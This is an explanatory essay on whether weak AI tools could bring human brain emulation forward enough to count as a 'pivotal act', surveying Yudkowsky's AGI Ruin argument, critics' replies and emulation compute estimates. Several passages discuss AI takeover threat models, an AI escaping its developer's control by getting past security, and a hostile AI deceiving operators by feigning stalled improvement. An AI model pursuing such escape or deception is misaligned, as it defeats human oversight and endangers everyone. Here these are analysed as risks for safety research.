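# Can a weak AI make brain emulation arrive early enough to matter? The no-weak-pivotal-act argument applied to emulation

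## What is a pivotal act, and what does it take to emulate a brain?

Brain emulation means modelling a brain's parts and their interactions on a computer closely enough that the model behaves as the brain does, and for the same reasons. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. Some people who worry about advanced AI see emulation as an escape plan, because human researchers running as software could think faster than everyone else and might work out in time how to make AI safe. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against every such plan that relies on a weak AI. Yudkowsky held that an AI strong enough to change humanity's situation decisively is too strong to be harmless through weakness alone. Whether this argument applies to emulation depends on what AI theorists mean by a "pivotal act" and what neuroscientists mean by "emulation".

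### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, a website on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines such acts as those that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition uses such a long time span because almost anything people do matters a little next year, but very little of it settles how humanity fares once machines are more intelligent than people. A pivotal act is thus a deliberate good action that decisively changes humanity's chances with advanced AI, which curing cancer would not do.

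Arbital calls the definition "guarded", meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write a manageable paper about robotic trucks putting drivers out of work. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if every link holds, the paper is still one small input among a great many. Arbital objects that arguments like this can make nearly any project look vital.

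Arbital's main example of an AI that falls short of a pivotal act is a theorem-checking oracle. Its operators restrict the AI to outputting proofs of theorems they chose in advance. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that a given theorem is provable. Such an oracle might speed up mathematics, which might help alignment research, but nobody has found a theorem whose provability would save the world. Arbital also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a non-pivotal event because it would not help solve the alignment problem.

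The other extreme is an AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). Arbital counts this as pivotal even if the prevention is temporary. It compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. The boundary between these cases is a matter of judgement, and Arbital treats some cases as borderline, including a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies.

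Alignment researchers once used "pivotal" for disasters as well as good acts. This left them without a precise term for the good ones, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for those and "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the term dates from 2015 but spread mainly in 2020 and 2021. The post objects that people had begun to apply it to anything that delays AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if somebody also has a plan for using the time. That condition will matter for emulation, because emulation, like delay, is a means to something else.

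Another commenter would drop the concept of a pivotal act altogether. The commenter argues that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence, and that a term singling out one heroic intervention draws attention away from the small measures that provide most of the safety. The concept's defenders reply that AGI destroys the world by default and that a smooth accumulation of small measures will not prevent it. The two sides therefore disagree about how bad the default is. Someone who thinks ordinary precautions will probably suffice has little use for pivotal acts, whether or not they involve emulation.

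### Passive safety, and the search for a limited AI

A system is *passively safe* if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if its goals were terrible, so nobody has to trust its goals or the safeguards around it. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Neither is useful for any pivotal act.

*Narrow AI* is trained for one kind of task, such as tracing nerve cells through microscope images, and has no useful ability outside it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Narrow systems are usually passively safe, but one that excelled at designing viruses might not be. A feeble general system would also be passively safe.

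People who expect AGI to be dangerous have reason to look for a pivotal act that a limited AI could perform. One laboratory's restraint does not stop the others, so somebody will sooner or later build an AI that causes a catastrophe unless something prevents it. AI itself may be the most powerful tool for preventing it. But an AI that could be trusted with the whole future would need the right goals, and nobody knows how to give it those. An appealing compromise is to build an AI for one decisive task and keep it incapable of much else. According to Arbital, choosing that task is the central question for all proposals to limit AI, and it is hard because most interesting tasks seem to need general abilities. If the AI is passively safe, the act is a *weak pivotal act*. Emulating human researchers is among Arbital's candidates for the task.

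### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning in this field than in ordinary speech, where it might cover any computer model that acts like a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An *emulation* does so by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. For example, a model can emulate a brain neuron by neuron and ignore the individual molecules, provided the molecules turn out not to matter.

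Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the author's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the author's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence of emulation, as Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one. The result was biologically meaningless, as the researchers intended, because a worm's brain does not control legs.

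The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives minimum conditions for a brain emulation. The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), distinguish types of cell, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Each neuron may be modelled as a single point without branches. A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate, and its faithfulness to the animal is measured separately. The conditions, as the website summarises them, do not include learning. An emulated researcher who could not learn would be of little use, though an emulated fly without learning might still be interesting.

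### Three requirements

Emulating a brain first requires recording its activity in the living animal. Fine electrodes detect the individual electrical pulses, or spikes, of up to a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope, reaches about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex but is too slow to show single spikes in many of them. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch what changes elsewhere, which shows cause as well as correlation. They use the recordings to set a model's parameters and later to check its predictions. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no experiment has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the nervous system in worms. Physical limits will probably prevent whole-brain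 recording in mammals for the foreseeable future.

The next step is to map the *connectome*, the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, including every neuron and synapse. Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called *proofreading*. Electron microscopes show the shape of the wiring well but reveal little about the molecules at each synapse, which help to determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve synapses while molecular labels stay in place. Mapping is easier than recording in one respect, because technicians can image dead tissue slowly and so don't face a physical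 limit of the kind that hampers recording.

Modelling turns the map and the recordings into a running simulation. Modellers write the wiring as a table of numbers in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign where the connection inhibits. In the simplest models, each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a fly model of this type that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing, and the strength of each connection was c × A_ij, where c is a single constant for the whole brain that the team found by trial and error. Surprisingly, such models have correctly predicted responses in the fly's feeding and grooming circuits. The table leaves out the real strength and delay of each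 synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, so modellers have to measure them, guess them or fit them to recordings.

### How far each animal has come

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986, but there is still no emulation of it. The most ambitious recent model, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues report that when experimenters activated neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the wiring diagram would not have predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, an important class of these chemicals. A human emulation may therefore not follow soon after a human connectome.

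The FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons and over 50 million synapses. A male's followed in September 2026, with 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, called it the largest brain map to date. It also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and Janelia Research Campus, in *Male CNS Connectome*, describes the whole map as fully proofread. Including the nerve cord lets modellers connect a simulated brain to a simulated body, and within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the code behind the videos and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Mineault found that most of the videos did not run a full loop from sensation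 to movement, and that in some, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behaviour.

Zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons in a transparent head, so researchers can film nearly the whole brain at work and then map its wiring. Having both for the same brain is rare and valuable because it shows directly how wiring relates to activity. Janelia Research Campus's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a collaboration with Harvard and Google, presents the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate, from a larva whose neural activity the team had recorded during a set of behaviours. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, a 2026 conference poster from Harvard, already uses such data to look for circuits that feed back on themselves. Harvard and Google have also released data on a second larva's brain, with 187,053 cell bodies including those in the spinal cord and ganglia,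 and opened it to outside proofreaders.

Researchers have densely reconstructed only small pieces of mammal brains. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 of them. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers have run networks that approach the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and were meant to test the hardware.

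In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish larva in three to eight years. It put human emulation a few decades away. If dangerous AGI arrives before then, emulated researchers will come too late to help unless something speeds up emulation. AI already traces most of the wiring in brain maps, and it could plausibly take on much more of the work of emulation. Could AI tools bring human brain emulation forward by decades and still be harmless?

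## Why would no weak AI be able to perform a pivotal act?

If bringing emulation forward would be a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's argument implies that no harmless AI could do it. The argument, which has nothing to do with brains, appears in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 5 to 9 address the hope of relying on a weak AI.

The argument assumes the competition described in Yudkowsky's point 4. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If all the large developers held back, weaker ones would gain that ability later. Only a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software would remove the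 deadline rather than postpone it.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's points are compressed and overlap a good deal. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. Once one developer can build an AI capable of killing everyone, others soon can too, and one of them will build it without making it safe.
2. A developer who builds a harmless AI and stops there does not change this. Somebody has to stop all the others, and doing so is a pivotal act.
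3. People cannot do this without AI, because the developers they would have to stop do not want to stop and are about as capable as they are.
4. An AI that makes the act possible must therefore do things that people cannot do and are not close to working out.
5. Ways of thinking that are good enough for this also work on other problems, including problems that people would rather the AI could not solve.
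6. So any AI able to perform a pivotal act is also able to cause a catastrophe. Its design has to make it safe, because weakness will not.

Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless somebody actively maintains the properties that keep it stable.

Let the required capability r(a) be the least AI capability with which anyone can perform an act a, and let the danger threshold d be the capability above which an AI is no longer passively safe. Yudkowsky claims that r(a) ≥ d for every pivotal act a. (Both quantities are too imprecise for exact equality to matter.) A single weak pivotal act, meaning one with r(a) < d, would refute the claim.

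An act that people can do without any AI has r(a) = 0. According to step 3, no pivotal act has r(a) = 0, and by steps 4 to 6, none has r(a) between 0 and d. These two claims need separate support, and someone could accept one without the other.

The notation also assumes that capability lies on a single scale. That assumption fails for a pocket calculator, which is better than any person at arithmetic but harmless. If more powerful systems can also be strong in some abilities and weak in others, d is a boundary around all the harmless combinations of abilities rather than a single number, and an AI might become very strong in one ability without crossing it. Step 5, the claim that the abilities that matter rise together, justifies treating capability as a single scale.

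### Two ways for a proposal to fail

People often suggest using AI only for some task X that seems safe. According to Yudkowsky, such proposals almost always fail for one of two reasons. Sometimes X requires powerful thinking that is not passively safe. More often, doing X would not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky's example of the second problem was having GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. This might improve public debate, but Facebook's AI laboratory would continue its work as before.

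In symbols, either r(X) ≥ d or X is not pivotal, in which case it does not matter how small r(X) is. Fixing one of these problems tends to cause the other. For example, making a task modest enough for a weaker AI usually makes it less decisive. Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a decisive enough task is burning all the world's GPUs. An AI would design microscopic machines that find and burn the chips wherever they are. He does not recommend this. He uses it as a stand-in because all the pivotal acts he knows of are too shocking for polite discussion, and he calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power a real one would need.

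That phrase leaves a gap in the argument. If burning all GPUs takes more capability than the least demanding pivotal act, the threshold d could lie between the two, so the danger of a GPU-burning AI does not prove that every pivotal act requires a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky evidently thinks the difference in capability is small, but offers no way to measure it.

### Why people cannot simply do it themselves

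Yudkowsky denies that a weak pivotal act exists, but he qualifies this with "and yet also we can't just go do that right now". If a few hundred engineers could permanently prevent dangerous AI with today's tools, they would not need to wait for a weak AI, and it would be puzzling that they had not already done it. In his view, nobody has done it because nobody can, since the opponents are on about the same level. People who turn to an AI in this position want it to find something they could not have found.

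This reasoning fits contests. When two sides are evenly matched, each responds to the other's extra effort with more of its own, so one can win only by having something the other lacks. Burning all the GPUs would be a contest because the owners would hide their chips, guard them and build more.

The argument applies much less well to a long job. People may know how to do every step of a project and still not have finished, because the steps add up to forty years of work. An AI that worked faster would let them finish in time, even if it had no ideas that they couldn't have had themselves. A scientific project like emulation is at least partly such a job. Brain tissue is hard to map, but it does not change in response to better microscopes, as an opponent might. Opponents would matter only later, when emulated researchers would have to affect what other developers do.

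However, if emulation also depends on discoveries that neuroscientists are nowhere near making, an AI that made them would be doing something people cannot, and Yudkowsky's reasoning would apply more strongly to that AI.

### Red cars and blue cars

An AI can surpass people at something without being a threat to them. *AGI Ruin* itself mentions AlphaZero, which went beyond all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both do what no person can, but neither could seize power. The argument therefore needs a reason why an AI that could perform a pivotal act would also have other abilities that make it dangerous.

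The reason Yudkowsky gives in point 8 is that the best and most easily found algorithms for what people want an AI to do also work for what they do not want. His example is that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. When training searches for an algorithm that drives red cars well, the ones it finds most easily deal with lanes, braking distances and other traffic, and do not depend on the colour of the paint. An algorithm that worked only for red cars would need something extra to make it fail on blue ones.

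Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended the idea with further examples in later discussions. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones. It is easier to teach a machine to navigate physical surroundings in general than to navigate everywhere except parking garages. An AI that was an excellent physicist could probably become at least a passable chemist or biologist, because forming hypotheses, planning experiments and noticing anomalies are much the same in all three subjects. Bensinger's evidence for this last claim is that the human brain can do every science without special machinery for any of them.

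How much these examples prove depends on how different the tasks are. The car example is about as favourable to Yudkowsky as possible, because colour is irrelevant to driving. The physicist is a better example, because it concerns open-ended research. Neither shows much about a program that proofreads brain maps. Its knowledge of cell membranes may well carry over to other tissues, but it is hard to see how that knowledge would help the program deceive its operators.

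Generalisation is therefore mainly a problem when a task requires many abilities. Burning all GPUs requires many, in large part because the owners would resist. The AI has to find hidden chips, design machines that work in unfamiliar places, and anticipate countermeasures. A system that can do all this has most of what it needs to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky adds that nobody could safely build up such abilities through millions of practice runs, though critics dispute this.

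### Evidence and inference

The only direct evidence that no weak pivotal act exists is that people have looked for one and, by Yudkowsky's account, nobody has found one. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search was. If p is the probability, before the search, that such an act exists, and q is the probability that the search would find it if it did, then the probability after a failed search is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). If p is 50%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9% when q is 90%, 33% when q is 50%, and 44% when q is 20%.

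Only a small community did the searching. Bensinger, who shares most of Yudkowsky's views on the subject, wrote in 2022 that there had not been very much serious analysis of the possible routes. This makes a q near 90% hard to justify.

The claim that rivals will resist is partly an observation and partly a political forecast. In 2022 Yudkowsky could point to large, well-funded groups, including Facebook's, whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. It was reasonable to conclude that they would not stop if asked. But what a few laboratory heads thought in 2022 is only weak evidence that no law, treaty or frightening accident will ever stop them.

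The claim about generalisation is an inference from how training works, with humans as the main supporting case. Unlike the political forecast, it can be tested directly, by training systems on particular tasks and measuring what else they become able to do. Yudkowsky's flat statement that there are no weak pivotal acts depends on all of these claims, so it cannot be more certain than the least certain of them.

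### Proving a negative

Readers soon objected that Yudkowsky was remarkably confident in a universal negative, since the claim covers every possible act, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied to the whole list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and made a related complaint about how Yudkowsky dismisses research projects. Christiano argues that whether a project can succeed depends on the best version future researchers might devise, so finding fault with one version does not show that the project will fail. He thinks Yudkowsky is suitably open-minded about unforeseen ways AI systems could cause trouble, but much less open-minded about unforeseen ways people could prevent it.

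Yudkowsky's defenders offered arguments meant to cover all pivotal acts at once. One is that an AI able to stop every other AI laboratory would have to get past their security. Its own developer presumably has similar security, so the AI could escape its developer's control too. This is a good argument against any plan to disable other laboratories by force, but it doesn't apply to plans that don't involve breaking into them.

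Another defence is that a committed group of people could do anything that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, so if the AI's help were enough for a pivotal act, the group would not have needed it. This ignores the amount of work involved. A clerk could do every calculation in a weather model with pencil and paper, but no country could hire enough clerks to finish tomorrow's forecast in time.

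### Does anything have to be pivotal?

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity, but considers an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. AI systems with good goals could help in several ways, none of which has to be decisive alone. They could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. They could also use up what Christiano calls "free energy", meaning the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if friendly systems have already repaired the weak points in insecure computers, a hostile one has fewer machines to take over.

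This objection is to step 2, the demand for an act that stops everyone else. It does not identify a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform, and the systems Christiano has in mind are safe because people have aligned them. One commenter replied that friendly systems may be unable to use up some of the free energy. In some fields attack may be much easier than defence, and the only way to use up the free energy before a hostile AI does may be something no decent institution would do. Somebody would then have to prevent the hostile AI from existing at all, which would again require something like a pivotal act.

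Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about politics. Christiano argues that a laboratory powerful enough to burn everyone's GPUs could just as easily dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates both how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. Restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. If people can achieve such a restriction by themselves, and it lasts, then r(a) = 0 for at least one pivotal act and step 3 is false. Elsewhere in the same reply, though, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that such a restriction would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious.

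The disagreement that matters most for emulation is whether AI will become very useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects that it will. In 2022 he foresaw systems that would generate ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, at first in a small way and long before any AI could double the pace of AI research. Systems that do these things are now in everyday use. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. In the terms used here, much valuable scientific work has a required capability below d.

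Christiano grants that this does not remove the problem. If people cannot solve alignment, it is not obvious that AI systems will, and the same systems speed up the development of dangerous AI. He also expects little time to pass between weak AI and very strong AI. So useful but still harmless AI may exist, but only for a few years, a short time for a project that would otherwise take decades.

Christiano also argues that in almost every field of research and development, it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it, so people might safely use ideas from an AI they do not trust. This could be a way out of the difficulty, but it would not provide a weak pivotal act in the sense defined above, because safety would depend entirely on how well people checked the AI's work.

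### Many institutions instead of one

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a single AI cannot be both weak and decisive, and concludes that nobody should try to save the world with one. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, earlier in 2022) criticises the idea that the best way to reduce the risk is for one team to use a safe AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, June 2022) explains some of the harm that such plans do. A laboratory that means to burn everyone's GPUs frightens the others into racing to get there first. It also has to employ people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

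Critch proposes reaching a pivotal *outcome* through a process that many institutions share. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed their own part. Critch considers the process safer, because the world changes piece by piece, and more practical, because it does not provoke the same alarm, but does not predict that it will succeed.

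A process of this kind could get around Yudkowsky's claim. Even if no weak AI could bring about the whole outcome, a weak AI might be able to do each part. Critch does not show that this is true of the immune system, and asks readers to assume that the outcome would be pivotal. Still, the possibility resembles the idea of dividing emulation into separate problems.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded milder than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked how secure "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AI would have to rewrite the world's software to withstand even Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly and rapidly accesses one part of a memory chip to corrupt the data next to it. He also asked who would run the pulse devices, and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers.

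A reader familiar with hardware security answered the technical part. A Rowhammer attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software, run code on it, and continue undisturbed for minutes or days. Without a superhuman AI, engineers can already build machines that run only fixed code and have three separate computers compare their results. Another reader pointed out that such simple machines could not recognise a rogue AI. A system that could do so would need data from many sources and frequent updates, both of which would expose it to attack. The example shows that a process, like a single act, can require a dangerous AI because one part of it does, even though the other parts may be easy.

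Bensinger, whose own preferred candidate for a pivotal act is the emulation of researchers, objected that extra steps, layers and participants add points of failure. They also make a plan harder to analyse and may hide where the difficult thinking happens. Bensinger expects the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless somebody intervenes, so any delay to the most careful developers is dangerous in itself. Bensinger thinks forbidding pivotal acts could be "safe" in the same narrow sense as American regulators' decision to block some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. That decision prevented any harm faulty tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

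Adding steps to a plan lowers its chance of success if every step must work, but raises it if any one step is enough. A plan with ten independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 90% chance, works about 35% of the time. But if three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, fewer than 1% get past all three. Bensinger's objection is right about plans in which every step must work, and building an emulation looks like one of them, since a map without a working model would not be enough. An immune system could consist mostly of redundant safeguards, although the political agreements needed to set it up would not be redundant.

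### Jumps and thresholds

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objects to dividing AI systems into weak and strong. *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, June 2022) contrasts a true jump with a steep slope that only looks like a jump from a distance. Kulveit thinks that many points in Yudkowsky's list, including 5, 6 and 7, assume jumps. On that assumption, AI systems can neither kill anyone nor help with alignment until the jump, after which they can do both. If progress is continuous, there must be systems in between. Some might be fairly general and slightly better than people in a useful field, but still bad at planning to kill everyone. Developers could test a model for signs of deception throughout its training, and slow down or stop if the signs grew stronger.

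Commenters doubted that continuity would help if progress were very fast. One imagined an AI that goes continuously from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would leave hardly anyone time to react. Kulveit answered that developers choose whether to keep training, and that sensible ones would stop at about human level. Another commenter asked how they would know when to stop, since a hostile AI might pretend to have stopped improving. Kulveit claims only that continuity probably gives people more than one attempt, not that it guarantees safety.

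One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's reasoning does not depend on a jump at all. If AI improves smoothly, it becomes able to kill everyone at some level X and able, with its operators, to perform a pivotal act at some level Y. Yudkowsky claims, as the commenter understands him, that AI reaches X before Y. This amounts to the formal statement given earlier, with d for X and the smallest r(a) for Y. The commenter is right that smooth progress does not change the order. If X does come before Y, systems between the two levels can kill everyone but cannot yet perform a pivotal act.

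Kulveit replied that X could change. At the time, no single AI could kill everyone, and people might keep it that way by strengthening the world's defences as AI improved. The commenter thought this unlikely. Defenders would have to keep ahead in nanotechnology, engineered plagues, nuclear security, power grids and probably other fields that nobody has thought of, and failing in two or three could be enough for disaster. They would also have to obey laws, cooperate across borders and worry about whether to trust their own AI systems. A hostile AI would look for flaws in the computers that control an army's nuclear weapons without waiting for permission, but the army would hardly give its own AI full access to them just to do the same.

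The required capability can also change. In a scientific project, people and weak AI systems keep the progress they make, which leaves less for a stronger AI to do. Mapping half of a brain, for example, helps with mapping the other half. Partial progress is less useful for burning the world's GPUs, because burning half of them would mainly warn the owners of the rest. For a project like emulation, r therefore depends on the hardest work that remains after weak systems have done everything they can.

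## Would bringing emulation forward count as a pivotal act?

Weak AI systems could do all the remaining work on emulation and still not perform a pivotal act, because the emulated researchers might think too slowly to outpace anyone or might arrive after AGI. People who expect emulated researchers to be decisive usually rely on an example on Arbital, which depends heavily on how fast the emulations run.

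### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

The AI in Arbital's example is a "genie", which carries out orders and has no larger projects of its own. Its designers have stopped it from modelling human minds in great detail, but it can design and build molecular machines. Its operators tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The genie works out how to do this without running a whole human brain as a test. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times human speed.

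Together the fifty do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work in each calendar year. A government could in principle get the same total by hiring half a million people, but much research has to happen in sequence because each idea depends on the one before, and hiring more people doesn't speed that up. An emulated researcher at this speed lives through 27 years in a day. Yudkowsky usually objects to safe-sounding plans on the grounds that another developer destroys the world six months later, but those six months would give each emulated researcher 5,000 subjective years.

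Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. The fifty researchers had been racing everyone else at equal speed, and the upload makes them so much faster that they have practically unlimited time to check their work. Arbital's metaphor for this result is a card that turns the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red. An act can therefore be pivotal without stopping rival developers. Arbital does not claim that the upload would save the world, since the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail.

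The example doesn't account for the fact that only thinking speeds up. An experiment that takes a day on an ordinary computer would feel like 27 years to a researcher running at this speed. Mathematical work on alignment would therefore gain enormously, but work that consists of training AI systems and observing them would gain much less.

In 2022, Rob Bensinger proposed a different use for emulations. Developers would use an AGI to build fast, accurate emulations and run thousands of copies of their best thinkers. The copies would monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Bensinger preferred this to burning all the GPUs because it is less destructive and the AI needed for it might be easier to align. These emulations would not need to solve alignment before a rival built AGI, but they would need some means of intervening and would have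 to keep watch for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI.

Neither proposal involves a weak AI. Bensinger's begins with an AGI, and Arbital lists uploading as a job for a "Task AGI", which is limited in what it does but still very capable.

### One AI or a set of tools

People who hope to reach emulation with weak AI instead imagine a set of research tools. One program would trace neurons through microscope images, another might fit a model's settings to recordings, and none of them could upload anybody. Scientists would still run the project, but they would finish it sooner. This work may require far less capability than inventing an uploading device from scratch. But the argument that the genie's work is pivotal does not automatically apply to these tools.

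Arbital's test for inflated claims is to look for a step where the proposed act is just one of many inputs to a large pool. The genie passes because the world would have no uploads without it. A program that traces neurons faster seems to fail, since neuroscience also depends on microscopes, money and trained staff, and would continue without the program.

The outcome here has a threshold, though, because emulation either exists before AGI or does not. A tool that brings emulation forward by some number of years raises the chance that emulation comes first by the probability that AGI would have arrived during those years. Suppose emulation would otherwise arrive at the start of 2048, and AGI has a 2% chance of arriving during 2047. A tool that saves one year then raises the chance that emulation comes first by two percentage points. That is close to Arbital's example of a card that raises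 the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, which is very welcome but not pivotal.

Tools that together saved twenty years might be pivotal as a group even though no single tool was. The group would then be more like one of Andrew Critch's pivotal processes than like the genie. A single tool could determine the outcome only if everything else were already in place and emulation would narrowly miss the deadline without it.

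Savings from AI are also easy to count twice, because forecasts may already include them. Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, describes PATHFINDER in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). This Google program cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. In estimating the cost of future brain maps, Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, and the essay's forecasts allow for large gains from AI. A better proofreading program would therefore not take many years off the forecast date. To do that, AI would have to do something Schons did not expect.

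### How fast would emulated people run?

The figure of 10,000 comes from a story in which an AI has mastered molecular machinery. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, estimates a much lower speed on chips that people can buy now, between one and five times that of a living brain. One emulation would need the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour. These are rough estimates, which djbinder made with a good deal of help from the AI model Claude.

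Memory largely determines the number of chips. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to keep the current state of each in fast memory. This takes a few million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. The central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that modellers can leave out many of the weakest synapses without doing harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. If they have to include them all, the number is closer to 40,000.

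Speed is limited because the chips have to finish each step together before they begin the next. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at five times human speed each step can take 20 microseconds. By djbinder's estimate, the arithmetic for the neurons on one chip takes about 11 microseconds, and the chips need the rest to pass signals to each other. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic. More chips would shorten the arithmetic, but at a hundred times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and return.

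At Arbital's speedup of 10,000 times, a step would last 10 nanoseconds. Light travels about three metres in that time, too short a distance to cross the large hall that 20,000 chips would fill. But distant chips would not have to exchange data at every step, because signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds. Scheduling that exploits this delay might gain a factor of ten or more, while going from 5 times to 10,000 times requires a factor of 2,000.

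With these numbers, Arbital's fifty researchers look very different:

| | Arbital's example | djbinder's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a living brain | 10,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Researcher-years per calendar year | 500,000 | 50 to 250 |
| Time each researcher has in six months | 5,000 years | 6 months to 2.5 years |
| H100-equivalent chips | not given | about 1 million |
| Running cost per year | not given | about $17.5 billion |

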